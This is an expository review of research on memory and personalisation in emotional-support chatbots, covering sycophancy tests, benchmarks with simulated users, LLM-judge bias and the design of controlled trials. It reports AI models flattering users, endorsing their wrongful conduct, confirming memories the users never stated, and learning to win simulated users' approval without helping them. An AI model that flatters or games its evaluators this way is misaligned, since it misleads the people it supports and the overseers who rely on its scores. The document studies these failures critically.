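Suppose the chatbot correctly remembers that the perfectionist whose presentation failed holds themselves to very high standards. When they bring up the talk again, this fact helps the chatbot avoid empty reassurance. A week later, they ask whether they were wrong to shout at a flatmate over a dirty cup. The chatbot may now use the same fact to excuse them, replying that anyone with such high standards would have been upset. Then they ask how to comfort their sister, who has failed her driving test. If the chatbot assumes that the sister also torments herself over small mistakes, it will misjudge how she feels.

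### "Was I wrong?"

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested questions like the one about the flatmate, using real people's chat histories. Thirty-eight US students used GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would normally use a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them, ended each with a question like "Was I wrong?", and had five models answer.

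The models answered without context, with two weeks of a student's conversation, or with a memory profile distilled from it. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
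|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most critical of the five models when it had no context, but with a profile it found no fault with the user about three times in four.

The models' understanding of the students probably didn't cause these increases. For two of the models, the students rated how well the model had guessed their personality, and higher ratings weren't associated with more flattery. Adding unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the models may have treated as an instruction to side with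 the user.

How a system stores memories also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats directly. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and the step that extracts memories from the chats accounted for a substantial part of it. One reason may be that summaries lose context.

### Is GPT 5.1 an exception?

GPT 5.1 shows that a model can have a user's profile without becoming more agreeable. But its advice wasn't especially good, because it found no fault in about two fifths of the cases where the forum did. The test may also have been easy, because the stories were unrelated to the students whose profiles the model received.

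Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles that were relevant to the user's message. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to make a model agree when it shouldn't with a particular invented person, and compared replies with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, including GPT-5.2. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

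Whether users seemed open to disagreement mattered more than the profile did. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open. People who are upset may often seem closed to disagreement.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, report much larger effects in 13 models. On their scale, 100 means a reply shows no bias towards the user's preferences. A profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49.0 to 1.2. Memories retrieved from earlier conversations barely changed either score, though a filter first decided whether the model needed any memories. These results probably exaggerate the harm, because the judge scored how far a reply had moved from a general answer towards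 what the user prefers, and so may have penalised some reasonable tailoring.

*PersistBench* (2026) separates three kinds of stored information that can lead a model to flatter the user: their strong beliefs, self-image and claimed expertise. The perfectionist's high standards are part of their self-image, and few people would think to delete a fact that seems so harmless from a chatbot's memory.

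Newer models therefore don't all seem to share GPT 5.1's resistance. All the models in these tests already have successors, and models differ so much that each new one needs its own test.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how such replies affect the person who asked. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

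In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't. The first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the second group, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they rated their chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

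In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

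The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the results can't show that flattery is worse than getting no advice. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict.

None of these chatbots had a profile of the user, but combining the results with those of Jain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what a profile might do. If a profile makes Gemini 2.5 Pro side with the user in 45 more conversations out of 100, and each of those lowers willingness to repair by 0.49 points, the average loss is 0.45 × 0.49, or about 0.22 points. With the increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, 7 more conversations out of 100, the average loss is about 0.03 points. These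 averages are small because most conversations wouldn't change, but someone whose conversation did change would lose about half a point.

### Different users, different accuracy

A profile can also distort how a model understands emotions, and can do so more for some users than others. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Fang, Xu and colleagues gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The correct answer is joy, but a model that has a profile of the user may answer pride or relief, even though the user's circumstances have no bearing on Kevin's feelings.

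The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles. In one, the person had money, useful connections and other advantages, and in the other they faced obstacles in the same areas. Nine human annotators had first checked the test, and the researchers dropped every question whose answer might reasonably depend on a person's background, which left 33. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

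| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Accuracy differed significantly between advantaged and disadvantaged users in seven models. Six were more accurate with advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate with disadvantaged ones. The gaps were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was 2.7 points, less than one question in 33. Having any profile at all lowered its accuracy far more, by about 11 points, and lowered Llama 3.2 90B's by at least 20.

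In another experiment, three models had to choose the best of four ways to handle a difficult emotion, this time for the user themselves. Claude 3.7 gave worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while a small Qwen model did the opposite. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, a developer has to measure it before correcting for it.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles. They attached random profiles to general questions. The preferred replies were correct, didn't let the profile affect the answer, and pointed out that it was irrelevant. After training on only 500 examples, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap against them. For Qwen-3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.3%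 and the gap narrowed from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models got worse at following instructions, Gemma by 4.1 points and Qwen by 2.1.

This remedy suits the researchers' test, which excluded every question where the user's background matters. In real support, background often matters. A single mother with two jobs who asks how to cope with stress needs advice that fits around her shifts, and a model trained to treat her circumstances as irrelevant could easily suggest a weekend retreat. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still use a profile when it was relevant.

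### Memories in the wrong place

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tests whether models bring up memories where they don't belong. Its 1,700 cases involve 20 users with long conversation histories. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others only seem related. For example, when a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, a model that relies too heavily on memory might suggest a coding project. Other questions test whether the model will accept a false fact, an extreme opinion or a false memory.

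The researchers measured repetition by asking sets of related questions and comparing the replies. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of replies. If the three pairs among three replies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2, or 20 out of 100.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores without memory, with simple retrieval of past passages, and with MemU, a more elaborate system that organises what it stores about the user. Higher scores are better.

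| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Questions that only seem related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Variety of replies | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| False facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Extreme opinions | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| False memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 |

Memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across all the models and memory systems. The memory systems often retrieved passages that were barely relevant to the question, and the models gave those passages more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

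False memories are especially worrying in emotional support. In one case, a user who hopes to become a counsellor asks whether the chatbot remembers them saying that counselling doesn't help in the long run, although they never said it. If the chatbot says it remembers, it confirms a discouraging belief about the user's chosen career.

Annotators kept a question only if they found the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the one without it. The benchmark therefore consists of cases where memory had already made a reply worse, so these scores don't show how often that happens in ordinary conversations.

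*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, which also includes cases where a preference should affect the reply. Someone who likes strongly rhythmic music may want it on a workout playlist, but not when they ask for something to help them sleep. For each request, the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, consider it alongside other options, or build the whole reply around it.

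When the preference should have been ignored, humans ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models were instructed to consider whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model did worst here. When there were several preferences at once, humans classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

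The models' replies mostly went wrong by limiting the advice to what a preference covered or by adding a preference to advice that didn't need it, and rarely by overlooking a relevant one. Wang and colleagues found a similar narrowing in replies to requests for advice. Without a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the suggestions that would have been useful to the person, and with one it mentioned 34%. A short list may be kinder to someone in distress, but only if it contains the suggestions that would help most.

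### What it costs to hold back

Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model replies. The more effective methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered scores on a separate memory test by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones barely changed memory test scores and improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. The memory test measures recall of facts from past conversations, so it shows how much information the methods lost, but not how much worse the support became.

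Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, works out whether the user wants the preference applied by considering how they phrased the request. It uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(intent | request, memory) ∝ *P*(request | intent, memory) × *P*(intent | memory)

The first term on the right is the probability that a user with a given intent would phrase the request this way. The second is the probability of that intent, given what the system remembers. A language model can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so it ranks the possible intents by each one and adds the two ranks.

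Suppose someone who loves strong rhythms asks for sounds to fall asleep to. They would probably have mentioned a beat if they wanted one, so a ranking based on the request's wording puts "ignore the preference" first, "mix both" second and "follow the preference" third. A ranking based only on memory of the user might put "follow" first, "ignore" second and "mix" third. Adding the two ranks gives "ignore" 3, "follow" 4 and "mix" 5, so "ignore" is chosen because it has the lowest total.

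In the harder version of RPEval, which involves several preferences at once, this method raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly from 40% to 52% and lowered the average severity of errors from about 3.5 to 2.5 out of 5. It also made the models overlook relevant preferences slightly more often. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, models using the method handled 83% of preferences correctly. Feng and colleagues describe this as resolving about 80% of the failures, but the models already handled 55% of preferences correctly without the method. Simply reminding the models to check whether a preference applied lowered the share from 55% to 24%.

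Wang and colleagues had more success with a two-step version, in which the model reasons about whether it needs the personal information before replying. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 21.5 to 81.0, close to the 99.4 it got with no personal information. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 without personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered most of its resistance to sycophancy, but the other models they tried didn't. A chatbot with this fix might stop mentioning the perfectionist's high standards but still side with them against the flatmate, and the perfectionist would have no way to tell that their profile had influenced the answer.

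## What can tests with simulated users show?

Developers can't ask a real person about every reply, and users may not notice when a chatbot's profile of them has distorted an answer. Researchers therefore do much of their testing with language models that play the user. These tests cost little, and no one is hurt when a chatbot fails. They can reveal faults, but they give only weak evidence that personalised support would help real people.

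### Why an outside judge may reward generic warmth

As the perfectionist's example suggested, a judge that reads only the transcript may overrate replies that are kind but generic.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three US universities, offers some evidence that LLM judges lean towards such replies. The researchers took 300 unfinished support conversations, most of them from ESConv, and collected replies from people and 16 models. Human evaluators and LLM judges compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

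The LLM judges agreed with the human evaluators in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (79.5%). But when the humans were divided, agreement fell to 61.3%, and the LLM judges more often picked warm replies that mentioned nothing specific to the conversation. People may disagree about a reply because its value depends on who receives it, so personalisation could matter most in these cases.

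The human evaluators preferred a model's reply to a person's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8% of the time; the rest were ties. But only twelve people wrote the new human replies, and Hippocratic AI's own model ranked second. None of the evaluators was the person seeking help, so even perfect agreement between them and the LLM judges would have shown only that outsiders like the same replies.

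### How EmoHarbor simulates a user's reactions

EmoHarbor, by Ye and colleagues, uses the simulated user as the judge. Each profile describes the user's background, personality and current problem, and includes a script of how they tend to react to different kinds of reply. The researchers based their 100 Chinese profiles on questionnaires from real people and used language models to expand them. The profiles cover 28 occupations and 16 kinds of problem.

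Language models then play three roles, each with its own instructions:

1. The **Thinker** reads the chatbot's latest reply and writes private notes on the user's thoughts, feelings and goals.
2. The **Talker** uses these notes to write the user's next message. Its instructions allow the user to argue, lose patience or leave.
3. The **Evaluator** reads the whole conversation and the private notes at the end, after at most 15 turns, and rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions.

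(GPT-4o plays the first two roles and Qwen3-235B the third.)

If the chatbot tells the perfectionist not to be too hard on themselves, the Thinker might write that the chatbot hasn't understood why the mistakes matter, while the Talker writes only "ok, thanks". A judge with only the transcript would think the user was grateful, but the Evaluator also has the Thinker's text, which shows that the thanks were merely polite.

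Two of the ten dimensions measure personalisation directly. Response appropriateness is how well the replies fit the user's background and needs, and adaptive strategy is how well the chatbot changes its approach as the conversation develops. The others are empathy, problem resolution, mood improvement, human-likeness, engagement, redundancy, consistency and safety.

The simulated users may be less individual than their profiles suggest. The Thinker's instructions include the same sample thoughts for every user, such as disliking bullet points, jargon and long replies. A chatbot could therefore score better by always avoiding bullet points, without learning anything about individual users.

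### Checking EmoHarbor against 183 real conversations

Ye and colleagues also recruited 50 people, each with a real problem to discuss. The participants talked to five chatbots in random order, for at least ten turns each, and rated them on the ten dimensions, which produced 183 usable conversations. The researchers then tested how well LLM judges could predict the ratings from the text alone, from the text and the person's profile, and from both plus the thoughts the Thinker had attributed to the person.

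These are the correlations between Qwen3-235B's scores and the participants' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Dimension | Text alone | With profile | With profile and simulated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response appropriateness | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive strategy | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Problem resolution | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Mood improvement | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
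| Empathy | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Information about the user clearly helped the judge, though it helped least with safety, which depends little on who the user is. The correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of response appropriateness is still modest. It means the judge's scores account for about 19% of the variation in those ratings (0.44 squared), up from 8% with the text alone. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the judge would correctly pick the higher-rated of two random conversations about 65% of the time, up from 59%. With only 183 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.55.

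The judge's scores are too inaccurate to show whether one conversation went well for one person. Comparing two chatbots' average scores over 100 users is more reasonable, because random errors mostly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the scores share, such as a bias towards long replies.

Some of the correlation may also come from recognising which of the five chatbots was better overall, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Giving the judge another participant's profile would have helped to show how much the right profile mattered, but the researchers don't report such a test. Participants rated the chatbots straight after talking to them, so even a perfect judge would predict how satisfied people were at the time, not whether they were better off later.

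The real conversations tested only the Evaluator. To check the Talker, human judges compared 50 pairs of simulated conversations and chose the full version over one with a simpler profile 64% of the time. The full version was therefore more convincing than the simpler one, but this doesn't show that it behaves like a real user.

### What the scores say about tailoring

On the Chinese profiles, Qwen3-235B had the highest average score of the 20 models at 4.13, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.12. GPT-4o scored 3.50, and SoulChat2.0, a small model specialised for mental health support, scored only 1.73. Simulated users also tended to stay longer with higher-scoring models.

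Ye and colleagues conclude that models are good at generic empathy but consistently fail to tailor their support. GPT-4o's scores fit this conclusion. It scored 4.60 for safety and 3.70 for empathy, but 2.79 for response appropriateness. The researchers' results for newer models, tested on 100 English profiles, do not fit it. In that test, GPT-5.2 scored 4.65 for response appropriateness and 4.66 for empathy, and its lowest score was 3.68, for mood improvement.

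EmoHarbor also can't show what tailoring adds. The chatbots' instructions include information about the user, and the paper doesn't report how the same chatbots score without it. A high score might reflect good use of that information or just good listening.

### Following a user's mood through a conversation

A single score at the end of a conversation can hide a lot of ups and downs. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, instead estimate the user's mood after every reply and calculate three measures from the series:

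- **Average level** is the mean of the moods.
- **Volatility** measures how much more readily the user moves up than down. Higher is better, despite the name.
- **Centre of emotion** is a pair of numbers, the average mood before a reply and the average mood after it.

The formula for volatility is

Σ *ω*(*e*ᵢ) × (*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ) × (*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼᵢ)

where the sum covers every pair of a lower mood *e*ᵢ and a higher mood *e*ⱼ. The term *m*ᵢⱼ is how often a user in the lower mood moves to the higher one next, *m*ⱼᵢ is how often the reverse happens, and *ω* gives more weight to improvements from very low moods.

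Suppose a mood can be bad (1), neutral (2) or good (3), and improvements from a bad mood count double. One user starts at 1 and then goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3. The average level is 14/6, or 2.33. From a bad mood, this user moved to neutral on one of two occasions, and never moved back. From neutral, they moved to good both times, and from good they fell back to neutral on one of two occasions. The volatility is therefore

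2 × 1 × (0.5 − 0) + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5

A second user also starts at 1, cheers up immediately and then slides back: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1.

| Measure | Steady improvement | Quick lift, then relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Volatility | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| Centre (before, after) | 2.00, 2.33 | 2.33, 2.33 |

The second user ends up feeling as bad as at the start, yet has the same average and a higher volatility score, because the one jump from bad to good counts for so much. Only the centre reflects the lack of progress. If the frequencies come from simple counting, the gap between the centre's two numbers is the final mood minus the first, divided by the number of replies. One jump would matter less in Tan and colleagues' 40-turn conversations, but the example shows why no single measure is enough.

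In one set of tests, GPT-4o played the user in 118 situations and sometimes received bad news partway through, such as being compared with more successful peers at a family gathering. A separate model scored the mood of each message, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100. Average mood scores in English ranged from 33.9 for a Mistral model to 49.0 for Kimi K2. A model designed for role-play scored only 34.9.

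In conversations from other datasets, the mood scores matched human labels for 75% of Chinese messages and 90% of English ones. That validates the scoring, but nobody checked whether a real person would have cheered up when the character played by GPT-4o did. These measures can also penalise a chatbot for causing useful discomfort. Suggesting that someone write to a difficult manager may lower their mood for the rest of the conversation and still be the most helpful thing the chatbot does.

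### Users who open up only when they feel heard

EmoHarbor and the mood tests use a general-purpose model to play the user. For *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to play users, partly on hundreds of thousands of messages that real people had sent to AI systems. Each simulated user has some things they will tell anyone, some they reveal only once they feel heard, and some they share only once they feel deep trust. The chatbot isn't told which things belong to which group.

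In one case, a simulated user who is about to get married says she is terrified of it. If a chatbot promises that she and her fiancé will be very happy, she replies only "mm." If it suggests that marriage feels like giving up her say in decisions, she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life, even though this reply sounds less warm than the promise.

Only 2.28% of turns in the real messages showed somebody opening up deeply in response to good support. This was too few, so the team generated more examples to fit psychological theories of trust. Real data therefore shaped how the simulated users talk, but much of what makes them open up comes from theory. If real people open up for other reasons, the benchmark gives high scores to the wrong replies.

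Liu and colleagues tested 28 models with 500 simulated users in English and Chinese. Most models were good at recognising emotions and respecting safety limits. They were weakest at helping users manage their emotions and at challenging them when appropriate, and nearly all often resorted to empty encouragement or forced positivity. No model earned the deepest level of trust within 20 turns. When other abilities were controlled for, simulated users tended to disclose less to models that were better at challenging them, so training a chatbot to maximise disclosure might also train it not to disagree.

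The benchmark has no comparison with human supporters, so it's unclear how well a counsellor would do on it.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison here, in which 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

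The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less than real people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Instructions based on these findings made GPT-5 mini more realistic in some ways but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

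Customer service is very different from support for grief or loneliness, and the people in this study were also playing a role. But experts who tried a simulated distressed client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) similarly found it too agreeable, shallow and polished.

Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, tested how emotional support models score when simulated users are less cooperative. They trained a simulator on 11,066 Reddit conversations so that it could play people who resist advice or say very little. Clinical psychology students judged it more realistic than three earlier simulators in most comparisons. Seven support models all got similarly high scores with the earlier, cooperative simulated users, but their scores fell and their ranking changed with the new ones.

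The models often apologised repeatedly to users who resisted advice, and kept questioning users who gave short answers. Two clinical psychology students rated 60 of the conversations to check whether the LLM judge's scores were lower simply because the user was unhappy. In the students' ratings, the quality of suggestions fell by 1.58 points out of 5, compared with 1.07 in the LLM judge's.

A harder simulator isn't necessarily more accurate. Reddit users may behave differently in a private chat, and Heo and colleagues' simulator often failed to show its assigned traits.

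*SimulatorArena* (2025) found more encouraging results using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulators given profiles of real users judged the assistants much as humans did. How far to trust a simulator therefore depends on the task, and a good match in tutoring is weak evidence of a good match in emotional support.

Tests with simulated users can overstate the benefit of personalisation, because a simulated perfectionist is instructed to act like one, whereas a real perfectionist sometimes just wants reassurance. Suppose a tailored reply gains one point when the profile correctly predicts what the user wants and loses one point when it doesn't. If simulated users follow their profiles 90% of the time and real people do so 60% of the time, tailoring gains an average of 0.8 points in the simulation but only 0.2 with real people. Simulations can also understate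 the benefit. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers differed less from group to group than real customers do, which would leave tailoring with less to gain.

### Do judges favour related models?

LLM judges seem to favour models from their own company. Liu and colleagues estimate the advantage at 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese, on a ten-point scale. The English advantage is larger than the 0.06 points separating the top three models in that language, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. In EmoHarbor, Qwen3-235B was the judge and also came first, by 0.01 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did well because of its training in Chinese, but favouritism could easily explain such a small lead.

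Liu and colleagues used judges from three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and treated each score as

score = quality of the model + leniency of the judge + error

Estimating leniency separately stops a strict judge from putting the models it scores at a disadvantage, but it doesn't remove favouritism, which is leniency towards particular models. Averaging over three judges would cut an advantage of 0.21 to about 0.07, which is still more than the gap between first and third place. The five highest-ranked models in English all came from the judges' companies, though these companies may make the best models.

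Adding more LLM judges can't correct a bias they all share. In HEART, judges from different companies agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people.

AI judges can also score every system too highly. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the customer-service agent seemed were higher than those from people who had used it, by 55% of the length of the scale. In ES-MemEval, GPT-4o gave full marks to conversations with itself.

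### Can training against a simulator inflate the scores?

A model trained with a simulated user may learn that user's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) shows this happening in tasks where a program can check whether the agent did the right thing. One agent trained with a simulated user that gave very predictable replies. Its scores with that user stayed high throughout training, but when GPT-4.1 played the user instead, its scores rose and then fell. A second agent, trained with a more varied simulated user, scored lower in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

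In emotional support, the obvious quirk of simulated users for a model to exploit is their agreeableness. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often go along with a model's errors, so training can teach the model to win their approval without helping them. This would be harder to detect than in LOGIGEN, because no program can check whether someone has received good support. One warning sign is that the scores of methods such as CARE and UKA varied a lot depending on which model judged the replies or played the user.

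Better simulators reduce the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar models, though these were simulated users too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For emotional support, those people would need to bring their own problems, as EmoHarbor's 50 participants did, because someone acting out another person's distress can't report whether the conversation relieved it.

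## What study design would show that personalisation itself helps?

To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers can randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which uses information about them. The trial needs enough people, followed for long enough, to detect a small difference in wellbeing.

### Why improvement isn't enough

Many people who feel better after using a personalised chatbot for a month would have felt better without it, because people tend to look for support when they feel worst, and a break-up usually hurts less a month later. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* reviews eight studies of people who used digital programmes while waiting for psychotherapy. Symptoms fell in seven, but only one study found that the programme worked better than a control condition.

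Friendly attention may also help, whether or not it is personalised. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier days' conversations with one group, had a summary of a questionnaire that the second group had filled in, and had neither for the third. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Without the third group, readers could easily have mistaken these changes for effects of personalisation.

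People can also feel known by a system that has no information about them. One example is the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague statements such as "you can be hard on yourself" as accurate descriptions of them in particular. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links this effect to people judging made-up AI predictions about themselves as valid and personal.

Believing that a treatment is personalised can change how people feel. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) applied painful heat to the arms of 85 young adults and gave them a fake pain-relief machine. Participants who thought the researchers had adjusted the machine to their genes and physiology reported 11% less intense pain with it on, compared with 3% less among those who thought it worked for people in general. Brief pain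 in a laboratory is very different from grief, but the same belief could add to the effect of a chatbot that seems to know its user.

### Choosing a control condition

Comparing a personalised chatbot with no chatbot measures the combined effect of everything about the chatbot. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, argue that a control condition should also provide attention and a plausible reason to expect improvement. They cite research in which collections of popular online content did nearly as well as purpose-built programmes (d below 0.15).

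In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) compared three groups in a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women: one used GPT-4 with instructions to be supportive, one used GPT-4 without them, and one was on a waiting list. Comparing the two chatbot groups shows what the supportive style adds, but not what personalisation adds, because everyone in the supportive group got the same instructions.

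The most direct control is the same chatbot without memory, which Kirk and colleagues later used in a large trial. But the two versions can differ in more than memory. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the chatbot in the memory group had nothing to remember on the first day, yet people were already less inclined to take its advice than people in the control group (d = −0.35). The researchers think its instructions on how to personalise may explain this. The two versions therefore need instructions as similar as possible.

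The version without memory also has to work well without it. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into categories using each person's past articles. With this history, the model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the same model with the history removed, but only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained without any history. A support chatbot that keeps trying to mention conversations it can't access would be a similarly weak comparison.

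A third option is to give the chatbot another person's profile. *SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a small precedent in emotional support. The study generated 3,229 support conversations from descriptions of people seeking help, then checked how many words the supporter's replies shared with the description of the person being helped and with a randomly chosen person's description. The replies shared more words with the right person's description, so they did reflect who they were for. This doesn't show that the replies were more helpful, and people with different problems would produce some of the difference anyway.

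Romanova and colleagues measured how much of such a difference comes from the topic:

| Replacement for the person's own history | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A random person's history | 10.1 |
| A similar person's history | 3.6 |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and content | 0.9 |

Most of what looked like knowledge of the individual was knowledge of their usual topics. The random history made the model 7.9 points less accurate than the one trained without any history. For people who weren't in the training data, their own history improved accuracy by only 0.65 points over a similar person's, which could be chance.

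For the perfectionist whose presentation failed, the equivalent test would give the chatbot the profile of another perfectionist with a similar problem. If the chatbot helped just as much, it would only have needed information about the sort of person it was talking to.

Swapping users' profiles is easier to test with simulated users or LLM judges than with people in distress, who might get replies about a relative they don't have or see a stranger's private information. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a judge given no information about the user preferred replies written without a profile 62.5% of the time. When the judge saw the user's profile, that figure fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, so the remaining 43% didn't depend on the profile being correct.

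Each control condition therefore answers a different question:

| Control condition | What a better result for the personalised chatbot shows | What the comparison can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | The chatbot helps in some way | Attention, expectations, general support and personalisation |
| Same chatbot without memory | Having information about the user helps | Better replies and the feeling of being known |
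| Random person's profile | The right profile is better than a wrong one | The benefit of the right profile and the harm of the wrong one |
| Similar person's profile | Details about the individual matter | Those details and any remaining difference in topic |

Using several of these controls together gives more information. In their sycophancy test, this let Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate the effect of the right profile from the effect of having any profile at all.

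### Separating tailoring from the belief in it

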